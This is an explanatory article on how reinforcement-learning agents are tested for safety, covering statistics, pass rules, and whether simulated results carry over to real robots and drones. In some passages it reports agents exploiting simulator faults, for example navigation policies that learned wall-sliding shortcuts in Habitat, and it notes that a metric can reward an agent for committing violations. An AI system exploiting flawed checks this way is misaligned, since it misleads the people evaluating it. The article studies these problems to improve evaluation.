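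One study concluded that researchers should not rely on bootstrap intervals with fewer than about 100 runs for each pairing of algorithm and environment. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs, unless one algorithm was clearly better in every environment. Highly cited papers often use one, three or five runs.

These numbers do not apply directly to every safety test. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, which is harder than comparing two methods. They also measured average return, not crashes. If one method crashes in 40% of episodes and another in 1%, and neither varies much between runs, a few runs are enough to show that the second crashes less often.

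Faster simulation also weakens the objection that running many seeds takes too much computing time. In the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues found that uncertainty intervals narrowed quickly up to five training seeds and slowly after that, so they used ten. They ran all their experiments on a machine with one graphics processor, so ten such machines could run a hundred seeds in the same time. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) also collects tracked experiments so that researchers do not have to reproduce every baseline. A safety tester could reuse these runs only if the relevant unsafe events were recorded or the policies were saved.

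Jordan and colleagues also argue that a ranking shows which algorithm did well but not why, a problem that cheaper computing does not solve. They therefore recommend "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Of the 144 experimental papers they surveyed from a major 2022 conference, 91% compared performance and 35% included an experiment of this kind. Training some Lunar Lander agents with the wind force as an extra input, as suggested earlier, would be one such experiment, and the effect of the extra input may be large enough to detect with a modest number of runs. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) raises the related concern that researchers have not worked out what their benchmark tasks represent, so even a precise ranking may have little meaning outside those tasks.

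### A fair comparison, step by step

1. Choose the safety measures, the acceptable limit and the number of training runs in advance.
2. Divide the conditions into three groups: one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test.
3. Give every method the same number of training steps, including any preliminary training.
4. Give every method the same tuning effort: the same number of settings to try, and the same number of runs for each setting.
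5. Choose the settings on the second group of conditions, then train again with new training seeds.
6. Test every final policy on the same test-episode seeds.
7. Report the results for each condition as well as the average.

Tuning one method more than another can make it look better when the two are equally good. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a new method, with one run each, and compares the best result with a single run of an older method. If every setting of both methods has a true average success rate of 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the best of the 20 runs will score about 89% on average. The new method then appears about 9 points better only because the researcher picked its best run. Training again with the chosen setting and new seeds removes this advantage.

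Shared test seeds matter because some test episodes are much harder than others. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that maintain computer systems, ran one agent with three test seeds and got overall scores of 7.3, 17.0 and 20.1. The benchmark therefore compares every method on the same schedule of faults. A comparison on one shared seed is fair, but the result might change with another seed, so a Lunar Lander test should use hundreds or thousands of seeds.

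Sharing seeds can also make a comparison more precise. Suppose two policies each fly the same 1,000 episodes:

| | Second policy lands | Second policy crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **First policy lands** | 965 | 5 |
| **First policy crashes** | 15 | 15 |

The first policy crashes in 3% of episodes and the second in 2%. If they had flown different episodes, the margin of error on this 1-point difference would be about 1.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With shared seeds, the 15 episodes in which both crashed do not affect the difference, so the margin falls to about 0.9 points, which is small enough to favour the second policy.

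Some researchers also pair training seeds. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) matches 350 training seeds across every condition it compares, then resamples the paired differences. This helps if a seed that is difficult for one method tends to be difficult for the other. Two neural-network algorithms may use random numbers so differently that matching seeds helps little.

Averaging crash rates over conditions can hide differences that matter when choosing a policy. If one policy crashes in 2% of episodes both with and without wind, and another in 0% without wind and 4% with it, their averages are equal. But the first is safer for someone who flies mostly in wind, and the second is safer for someone who flies mostly without it.

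### Reward against cost

Agents may also differ in how much reward they give up to avoid danger. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on both reward and cost, and better on at least one. If neither dominates, the choice depends on how much risk the user will accept.

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, provide examples from a benchmark built on the video game Doom. The agent sees the world through a first-person camera and has to recognise hazards in the image. There are six tasks:

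| Task | Objective | Source of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Deliver weapons to a zone | Carrying too much weight |
| Volcanic Venture | Collect items from platforms | Standing on lava |
| Remedy Rush | Collect health items | Picking up harmful items |
| Collateral Damage | Hit distant moving targets | Harming neutral characters |
| Precipice Plunge | Descend a cave | Damage from falls |
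| Detonator's Dilemma | Explode barrels | Harming neutral characters or itself |

Each task has three levels, and the higher ones often add new features. In Remedy Rush, for instance, the lights go out at intervals from level 2 onwards.

These are the results of three methods on level 1 of Remedy Rush, where the cost budget is 5:

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.78 | 52.44 |
| PPOPID | 38.19 | 4.90 |
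| PPO-Lagrangian | 36.37 | 5.25 |

PPOPID dominates PPO-Lagrangian, with a higher reward and a lower cost. PPO has a higher reward than PPOPID but over ten times the cost, so neither dominates the other. These are averages over five training seeds, and the gap between PPOPID and PPO-Lagrangian is small enough that more runs might change the result.

#### The ranking in HASARD

PPOPID is a Lagrangian method that adjusts its penalty with a feedback controller of the kind used in industrial machinery. The controller responds to how far the cost currently exceeds its limit, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing. Tomilin and colleagues judged PPOPID arguably the most effective of the six methods they tested, because it consistently met the constraints and usually earned more reward than the others.

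P3O stayed within the cost budget slightly more often than PPOPID, but PPOPID exceeded it by much less. PPOPID's average cost was over the budget in 9 of the 18 combinations of task and level, though never by more than 5%. P3O's was over in 8, but in Precipice Plunge it reached more than eight times the budget.

The order of training also mattered. On level 3 of Remedy Rush, PPOPID earned a reward of 6.65 after 300 million steps on that level alone. It earned 18.82, still within the budget, after training for 100 million steps on each level in turn. A fair comparison requires equal training steps, but a method's result also depends on how those steps are divided among levels.

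#### Changing the penalty weight

Another of the six methods, PPOCost, multiplies the cost by a fixed weight and subtracts it from the reward. In an additional experiment, Tomilin and colleagues varied this weight on level 1:

| Penalty weight | Remedy Rush reward | Remedy Rush cost | Precipice Plunge reward | Precipice Plunge cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.94 | 50.49 | 609.65 | 408.35 |
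| 0.5 | 57.04 | 23.06 | 441.61 | 399.14 |
| 1.0 | 18.30 | 6.03 | 196.93 | 2.29 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 203.46 | 1.20 |

In Remedy Rush, as the weight increased, the agent went steadily from high reward and high cost to doing nothing. In Precipice Plunge, the cost hardly changed between weights of 0.1 and 0.5, then fell almost to zero at 1.0. The trend is more reliable than the exact values, since in the main experiment PPOCost earned 28.21 in Remedy Rush with the same weight of 1.0.

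The same algorithm can produce agents that behave recklessly or timidly depending on a single setting. To compare two methods fairly, a tester can train each with several penalty weights or cost budgets and plot reward against cost. If one method's curve is always above the other's, that method earns more reward at every level of caution. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much cost the user will accept.

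### Two rules for passing a safety test

A pass rule turns these measurements into a verdict, and two rules in current use can give opposite verdicts on the same agent.

#### Average cost within a budget

DSRL is a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DSRL and divides an agent's average cost per episode by the budget. An agent counts as safe if this normalised cost is below 1. The original protocol averages the result over three budgets, three training seeds and 20 test episodes.

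Averaging normalised cost over several budgets can hide a violation. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the budgets for Safety-Gymnasium tasks as 20, 40 and 80. A policy with an average cost of 30 has normalised costs (cost divided by budget) of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Their average is 0.875, which is below the limit of 1, so the policy passes even though it exceeds the budget of 20.

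The choice of budget can also change whether an agent passes. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a single budget of 10 for these tasks. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded data, passed the CarGoal1 task in the 2023 results with a normalised cost of 0.33. That corresponds to an average cost of about 11, which is over the newer budget. In the 2026 results, its normalised cost was 1.54.

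Keswani and colleagues report that their method, FOCAL, met the cost limits on all the tasks they tested. On CarGoal2, its normalised cost averaged 0.65 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs can't be negative, one run must have averaged about 1.9 times the limit, so that policy would have failed on its own even though the method's average met the limit.

#### Episodes without any violation

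Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, reject positive budgets for hazards such as collisions with people, where no number of failures is acceptable. They require

$$P(\text{the cost is above 0 at any step}) = 0$$

and measure progress by the share of episodes with no violation.

Suppose a robot clips the edge of a hazard zone for 10 steps in every episode, at a cost of 1 per step. Its average cost is 10, so it passes a test with a budget of 25, even though every episode contains violations. Another robot avoids the zone in 97% of episodes but gets stuck inside it for 1,000 steps in the other 3%. Its average cost is 30, so it fails the budget test but would pass one that required 95% of episodes to be free of violations.

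SB-TRPO is a training method for the stricter goal. At each update, it calculates the largest reduction in cost that a small change to the policy could achieve. It then requires only a fraction of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, which leaves some freedom to raise the reward. When the policy breaks the constraint, CPO updates it only to reduce cost, and can end up with a policy that is safe but does little.

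Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten existing methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five training seeds. These are some of the results for Point Goal:

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 18 | 2.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 17 | 0.11 |
| CPO | 86% | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 42 | 2.8 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 88 | 6.5 |

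SB-TRPO would meet the usual cost budget of 25, although it broke the safety rule in almost a third of its episodes. TRPO-Lagrangian had nearly the same average cost but broke the rule in fewer episodes, so its violations in those episodes were longer or more numerous. None of the five agents beats another on both average cost and average reward.

Across the seven tasks, SB-TRPO completed between 66% and 100% of episodes without a violation. It usually offered a better compromise than the other methods, which tended to be either less safe or much less successful at the task. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

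Wagner and colleagues also report "safe reward", which replaces the return with 0 in any episode that has a violation. This works well for agents with positive returns. An agent with negative returns, such as CPO on Point Goal, can improve its score by committing a violation, so a tester should report the share of episodes without violations separately.

The comparison probably favours SB-TRPO somewhat. The existing methods ran with a budget of zero, although many were designed for positive budgets. With a zero budget, a Lagrangian penalty can rise but never fall, so the result depends heavily on the penalty's starting value. Wagner and colleagues also tried a budget of 15. The existing methods then became much less safe with little extra reward on the easier tasks, and clearly less safe with modest extra reward on the harder ones. All the figures come from the last 50 episodes of training,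 so testing the final policies separately, on shared test seeds, would give firmer evidence.

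## What results on simulated hazards can and cannot show

Suppose agent A crashes in 1% of simulated landings and agent B in 3%. To conclude that A would be safer on a real vehicle, a tester has to assume four things:

- The simulator's physics is accurate wherever it affects crashes.
- The simulated hazards resemble the real ones.
- The hazards are about as common in the test as they are in use.
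- The ranking of the two agents stays the same outside the simulator.

A tester can check the last assumption directly by running the same agents on a real machine, as several research groups have done with robots. Nobody can do this for Lunar Lander, because it does not model any particular spacecraft.

### Faults in the Lunar Lander code

The Farama Foundation's documentation lists two faults in its Lunar Lander simulation. One is that the side thrusters, which would be fixed in place on a real craft, change position on the lander's body as it tilts, so the same burst of thrust turns the lander by different amounts at different angles.

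The other fault is that the observed quantities have inconsistent units. To convert them to the simulator's own units, a tester has to multiply the horizontal position by 10, the vertical position by 6.67, the angular velocity by 2.5, and the linear velocities by the factors given earlier, 5 and 7.5.

The inconsistent units also affect the reward, because the shaping formula uses the observed values. A lander drifting sideways at 1 unit per second loses 20 points of shaping, while one descending at the same speed loses only about 13. The reward therefore gives the agent less incentive to soften a vertical impact than to stop a sideways drift. The units can also distort a hazard that a tester adds. A circle with a radius of 0.1 in the observed coordinates is really an oval, 2 units wide and 1.3 units high.

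During training, the agent fires the side engines at many angles, and the algorithm reinforces whatever works at each angle, including actions that work because of errors in the simulated physics. If the misplaced thruster turns the craft faster at a certain tilt, the policy may come to rely on that tilt for quick corrections. With correctly placed thrusters, the same action would turn the craft less, and it might reach the ground still leaning. A tester can measure this dependence by correcting the thruster positions in the code and rerunning the same policy on the same test-episode seeds.

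### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) documented agents that had learned to exploit a fault of this kind. They used reinforcement learning to train nine navigation policies in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. They then scanned a laboratory room in 3D and ran every policy both in the simulated copy and on a small wheeled robot in the real room. Each policy attempted five routes three times in each of three obstacle layouts, for a total of 405 real runs that took about 40 hours.

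When a simulated robot hit a wall, the Habitat simulator let it slide along the wall, and the policies learned to use this to take shortcuts. The shortcuts failed on the real robot because it stopped on contact. Nearly all the policies had success rates close to 100% in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

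Kadian and colleagues then searched for simulator settings that gave a higher correlation. The best settings, with no sliding and no simulated motor noise, raised the correlation to 0.84. On a score that also rewards short routes, the number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the search used the same nine policies and the same room. But sliding has a clear physical explanation, so removing it should help elsewhere too.

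Sliding is still common in tests of navigation agents. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six published agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. With sliding on, each agent made contact with an obstacle in 38.5% to 56.8% of its successful episodes. Switching sliding off lowered the agents' success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and OmniNav fell from first place to third.

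Results also depend on how a program detects collisions. Some programs record a collision only when the robot tries to move and stays where it is. A sliding robot keeps moving, so this method found no collision in 78% to 88% of the episodes that contained one.

### A more realistic lander

One response to these problems is to build a better simulator. The craft in *DreamLander* has six degrees of freedom, so it can move in three directions and rotate about three axes. Its dimensions and engines are based on the Apollo lunar module.

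| | Lunar Lander | DreamLander |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Two directions, one angle | Three directions, three angles |
| Sensors | Exact | Noisy readings of height, velocity and rotation |
| Control | Engines on or off, 50 times a second | Variable forces and torques, 10 times a second |
| Ground | Random slopes around a flat pad | Craters, hills and rocks |
| Safe landing | At rest, with the body off the ground | Within 2 metres of the target, at no more than 0.3 metres per second |
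| Mass | Constant | Constant |

The landing limits are deliberately stricter than those of the Apollo missions. The policy met them in 92 of 100 landings. When the target moved 10 metres along one axis and 5 along the other, the policy met them in 81 of 100. Of the other 19 landings, 12 were too fast and 7 were crashes. The difference of 11 percentage points has a margin of error of about 9, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

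*DreamLander* attributes the extra failures to uneven ground. The policy tends to descend until it hovers just above the surface and then move sideways to the target, so it can hit rising ground on the way. This is a useful finding that a test with a single target would have missed.

The model still leaves out a good deal. It keeps the craft's mass constant although the engine burns fuel, but this error is minor because, by a rough calculation, an engine like Apollo's would burn about 300 of the craft's 15,000 kilograms, or 2%, in a 40-second descent. More seriously, the test does not cover a stuck thruster, because the policy commands only the total force and torque, and the model assumes the thrusters share these evenly. The policy also uses no camera images and receives part of its information directly from the simulator. Every test flight started between 130 and 150 metres up, the same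 range used in training.

DreamLander's added detail also does not show that the results would hold for a real craft, because the study includes no real flights for comparison. Kadian and colleagues argue that a simulator should be judged mainly by how well it predicts the results of real-world comparisons, not by how realistic it looks. DreamLander is a more plausible model than Lunar Lander, but by that standard it is just as untested.

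### How common and how harmful the hazards are

Testers often make hazards more common than they are in real life, because a test with few hazards produces few failures. This can change which agent looks safer. Suppose two policies have these crash rates:

| | Calm air | Strong wind |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0% | 10% |
| Policy B | 1% | 4% |

In a test where half the episodes have strong wind, agent A crashes in 5% of episodes and agent B in 2.5%. At a site where 5% of landings have strong wind, A would crash in 0.5% of landings and B in about 1.2%. B is safer only if strong wind affects more than one landing in seven.

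Testers who don't know how often each condition occurs in practice can publish a separate crash rate for each one, so that users can weight the rates by the frequencies they expect. This does not help with hazards that are missing from the test.

Simulated hazards may also differ from real ones in the harm they do. In the navigation tests by Pham and colleagues, a collision means only that the simulator cut short the robot's movement. The record does not include force, speed or damage, and the buildings contain no moving people. A policy that often brushes against door frames could look worse than one that occasionally drives into a glass table at full speed.

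A safety method that works on one kind of hazard can also work poorly on another. Combining several networks reduced lava deaths in the grid worlds described earlier but barely reduced deaths in CoinRun. A result for one hazard is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both are simulated.

### Whether rankings carry over to real robots

Most recent comparisons of simulated and real results use robot arms, and many of the policies were trained on human demonstrations, not rewards. These comparisons are therefore better evidence about simulators than about reinforcement learning.

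*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes three measures of agreement. Pearson correlation, which Kadian and colleagues used, measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the policies. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also takes into account how much each ordering mistake matters:

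$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i-R_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

Here *N* is the number of policies, and *S<sub>i</sub>* and *R<sub>i</sub>* are the simulated and real success rates of policy *i*. The last factor is 1 if the simulation puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 75% and 30%, and the simulation swaps the top two. The largest error for each of those two is 5 points, the gap between their real success rates. The third policy is ranked correctly, so its error is 0 and the MMRV is (5 + 5 + 0) / 3, or about 3.3 points.

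Several studies found close agreement between simulated and real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated results with 752 real attempts to pick up objects and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. In *H2RBench* (2026), which covers four training methods and four tasks, the figures were 0.97 and 0.94 for policies trained only on robot data. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five policies on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on a real arm, and the policies ranked in the same order in both, which a random ordering would do once in 120 times.

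The simulated success rates were less reliable than the rankings. Every policy in *SO-101 Bench* did better in simulation than in reality. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulation ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, but most of its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) identified the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, although its simulated success rates were off by an average of 31 percentage points.

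Other rankings carried over less well. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared five policies and found a Kendall correlation of 0.60. This measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so two of the ten pairs were in the wrong order.

*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) gives results for nine policies on both simulated and real tasks. The best and worst policies were the same in both, but the second-best policy on the real robot tied for seventh in simulation. The Spearman correlation between simulated and real success rates is about 0.58. The simulated and real tasks were not matched copies, and most real success rates were below 5%, so some of the disagreement may be chance.

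A policy can behave differently in simulation and in reality even when its success rates are similar. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but moved differently in each setting. For a safety test, that difference could matter more than the success rate, for instance if only one of the movements passes close to a person's hand.

Reinforcement learning developers often have to choose between similar policies saved late in training. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) examined this problem with walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The policies earned different rewards on the real robot, but their ordinary simulated scores were almost the same, so the best policy could not be identified from those scores. A simulation may therefore be of little use for choosing among good policies, even if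 it can separate them from bad ones.

### Whether safety rankings carry over

The studies above mostly measured success. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also compared safety violations, such as knocking over or dropping an object. They tested three robot-arm policies on two tasks, retrieving an object from among tableware (Clutter) and opening a drawer (Cabinet). Each policy made 30 attempts at each task in simulation and 30 on a real arm. They then repeated the tests after changing the target object's appearance or the objects' positions.

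Across these 12 combinations, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for success without a violation. For violations, it was 0.09, which means that the simulated rate said almost nothing about the real one. The counts under shifted conditions show how large the errors were:

| Task | Policy | Violations in 30 simulated attempts | Violations in 30 real attempts |
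|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | π<sub>0.5</sub> | 0 | 17 |
| Clutter | π<sub>0</sub> | 0 | 20 |
| Clutter | GR00T N1.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Cabinet | π<sub>0.5</sub> | 4 | 19 |
| Cabinet | π<sub>0</sub> | 6 | 14 |
| Cabinet | GR00T N1.6 | 9 | 4 |

A tester who relied on the simulation would have concluded that all three policies were safe on Clutter. On Cabinet, the order of the policies was reversed.

A plausible explanation is that success depends mainly on the arm's overall movement, while knocking over a cup can depend on friction and a few millimetres of contact, which are harder to simulate. The method may also explain part of the disagreement, because the real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged the real attempts while a program judged the simulated ones. But those differences would have to be very large to explain 53 violations in 90 real attempts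 at Clutter and none in simulation.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a better result. Its policy had a safety rate of 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% over 500 trials with a real wheeled robot, although its success rate fell from 98.3% to 90.0%. The training method favoured caution and the policy kept well away from obstacles, so small errors in the simulator were less likely to cause a collision. But the laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, and close agreement for one policy does not show that a simulation can rank several policies.

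### What a simulated failure proves

A failure in simulation is stronger evidence than a success. If a developer claims that a policy lands safely in Lunar Lander at every wind power up to 15, a single crash at 12 refutes the claim, while a thousand safe landings only make it more likely. This is a good reason to run simulated tests even when the simulator is crude.

However, a crash in simulation refutes a claim about a real vehicle only if the simulator is accurate in that situation. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested whether simulated faults in a search-and-rescue drone's control software also occurred in flight. In 11,160 simulated tests, the researchers found eight faults that appeared genuine, and they tried to reproduce six of them on a real drone. Four occurred again, including one in which the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The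 other two, which both involved a geofence (a virtual boundary that the drone should not cross), did not, apparently because the simulator modelled this feature badly.

Simulated attacks can also exaggerate danger. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared simulated and real-track tests of a small self-driving car. Deliberately altered images caused many failures in simulation, but these did not match the real car's failures.

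A simulated crash is a strong reason to investigate, and the next step is to repeat the case on the real machine if that is safe. If it isn't, the tester can examine the physics involved. A lander's crash in a light, steady wind is hard to blame on the simulator, because simulating that case correctly takes only simple mechanics. A crash that depends on the simulator's misplaced side thrusters may be irrelevant to a real craft.

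### Tests designed by a method's own authors

Researchers made many of the Lunar Lander modifications described earlier while testing their own methods. They know what their method does well, so they may unintentionally choose a hazard that suits it. For example, a method that estimates the wind from recent observations will do well in a wind that changes slowly. If the researchers test only that kind of wind, readers will not learn how the method copes with sudden gusts.

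The random landing bonus shows how much the choice can matter. MIX did well in its authors' version. Mead and colleagues had a sound reason for changing the bonus, but in their version MIX failed and their own method succeeded.

Researchers often have to design their own tests because no existing benchmark contains the hazard they want to study. A test designed for one method can show that the method works as intended, but it is weak evidence that the method is better than others in general.

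Several precautions make such a test more convincing, and Pham and colleagues used most of them. They had developed a guard, a program that blocks forward moves likely to hit something and steers the robot away. They tested it on agents and routes that other researchers had published, fixed its settings before the evaluation, and released their code. In a later check on one agent, a safety distance of 10 centimetres gave a higher success rate than the 5 centimetres they had fixed (59.1% against 57.4%), but they kept the original setting for their main results.

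They also reported results under both collision rules. With sliding off, the guard raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. With sliding on, success rates hardly changed, although collision-free successes rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points. Reporting only the first result would have hidden how much the benefit depended on the rule.

Published code lets other researchers test another method on the same hazards or add new ones, but the original authors still influence which hazards are included. To remove that influence, someone else has to choose the hazards, preferably after the method is finished. Fixing the test conditions in advance, as Peng and colleagues did with 1,000 locked scenarios, also prevents authors from dropping conditions in which their method did badly.

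Developers create a similar risk when they tune their agents to a public test. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* therefore included only policies that were on the benchmark's leaderboard on 3 July 2026.

### Safety problems without a collision

Some dangerous behaviour never appears in a collision count. In one of the drone faults confirmed in real flight, the software ignored the pilot's command to take control during take-off. The drone hit nothing, so a test that counted only collisions would have recorded a safe flight. To detect this fault, the tester has to send commands during the flight and check that the drone obeys them.

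A wrongly specified goal is harder to detect, because the agent may do exactly what its reward encourages. If the designer enters the wrong coordinates for the pad, a skilled lander will touch down gently in the wrong place, perhaps among people or equipment that the simulation does not include. Adding wind or rocks would make the flying harder but would not reveal the mistake. To find it, someone has to compare the goal with what the designers wanted, which the hidden performance function made possible in the boat race.
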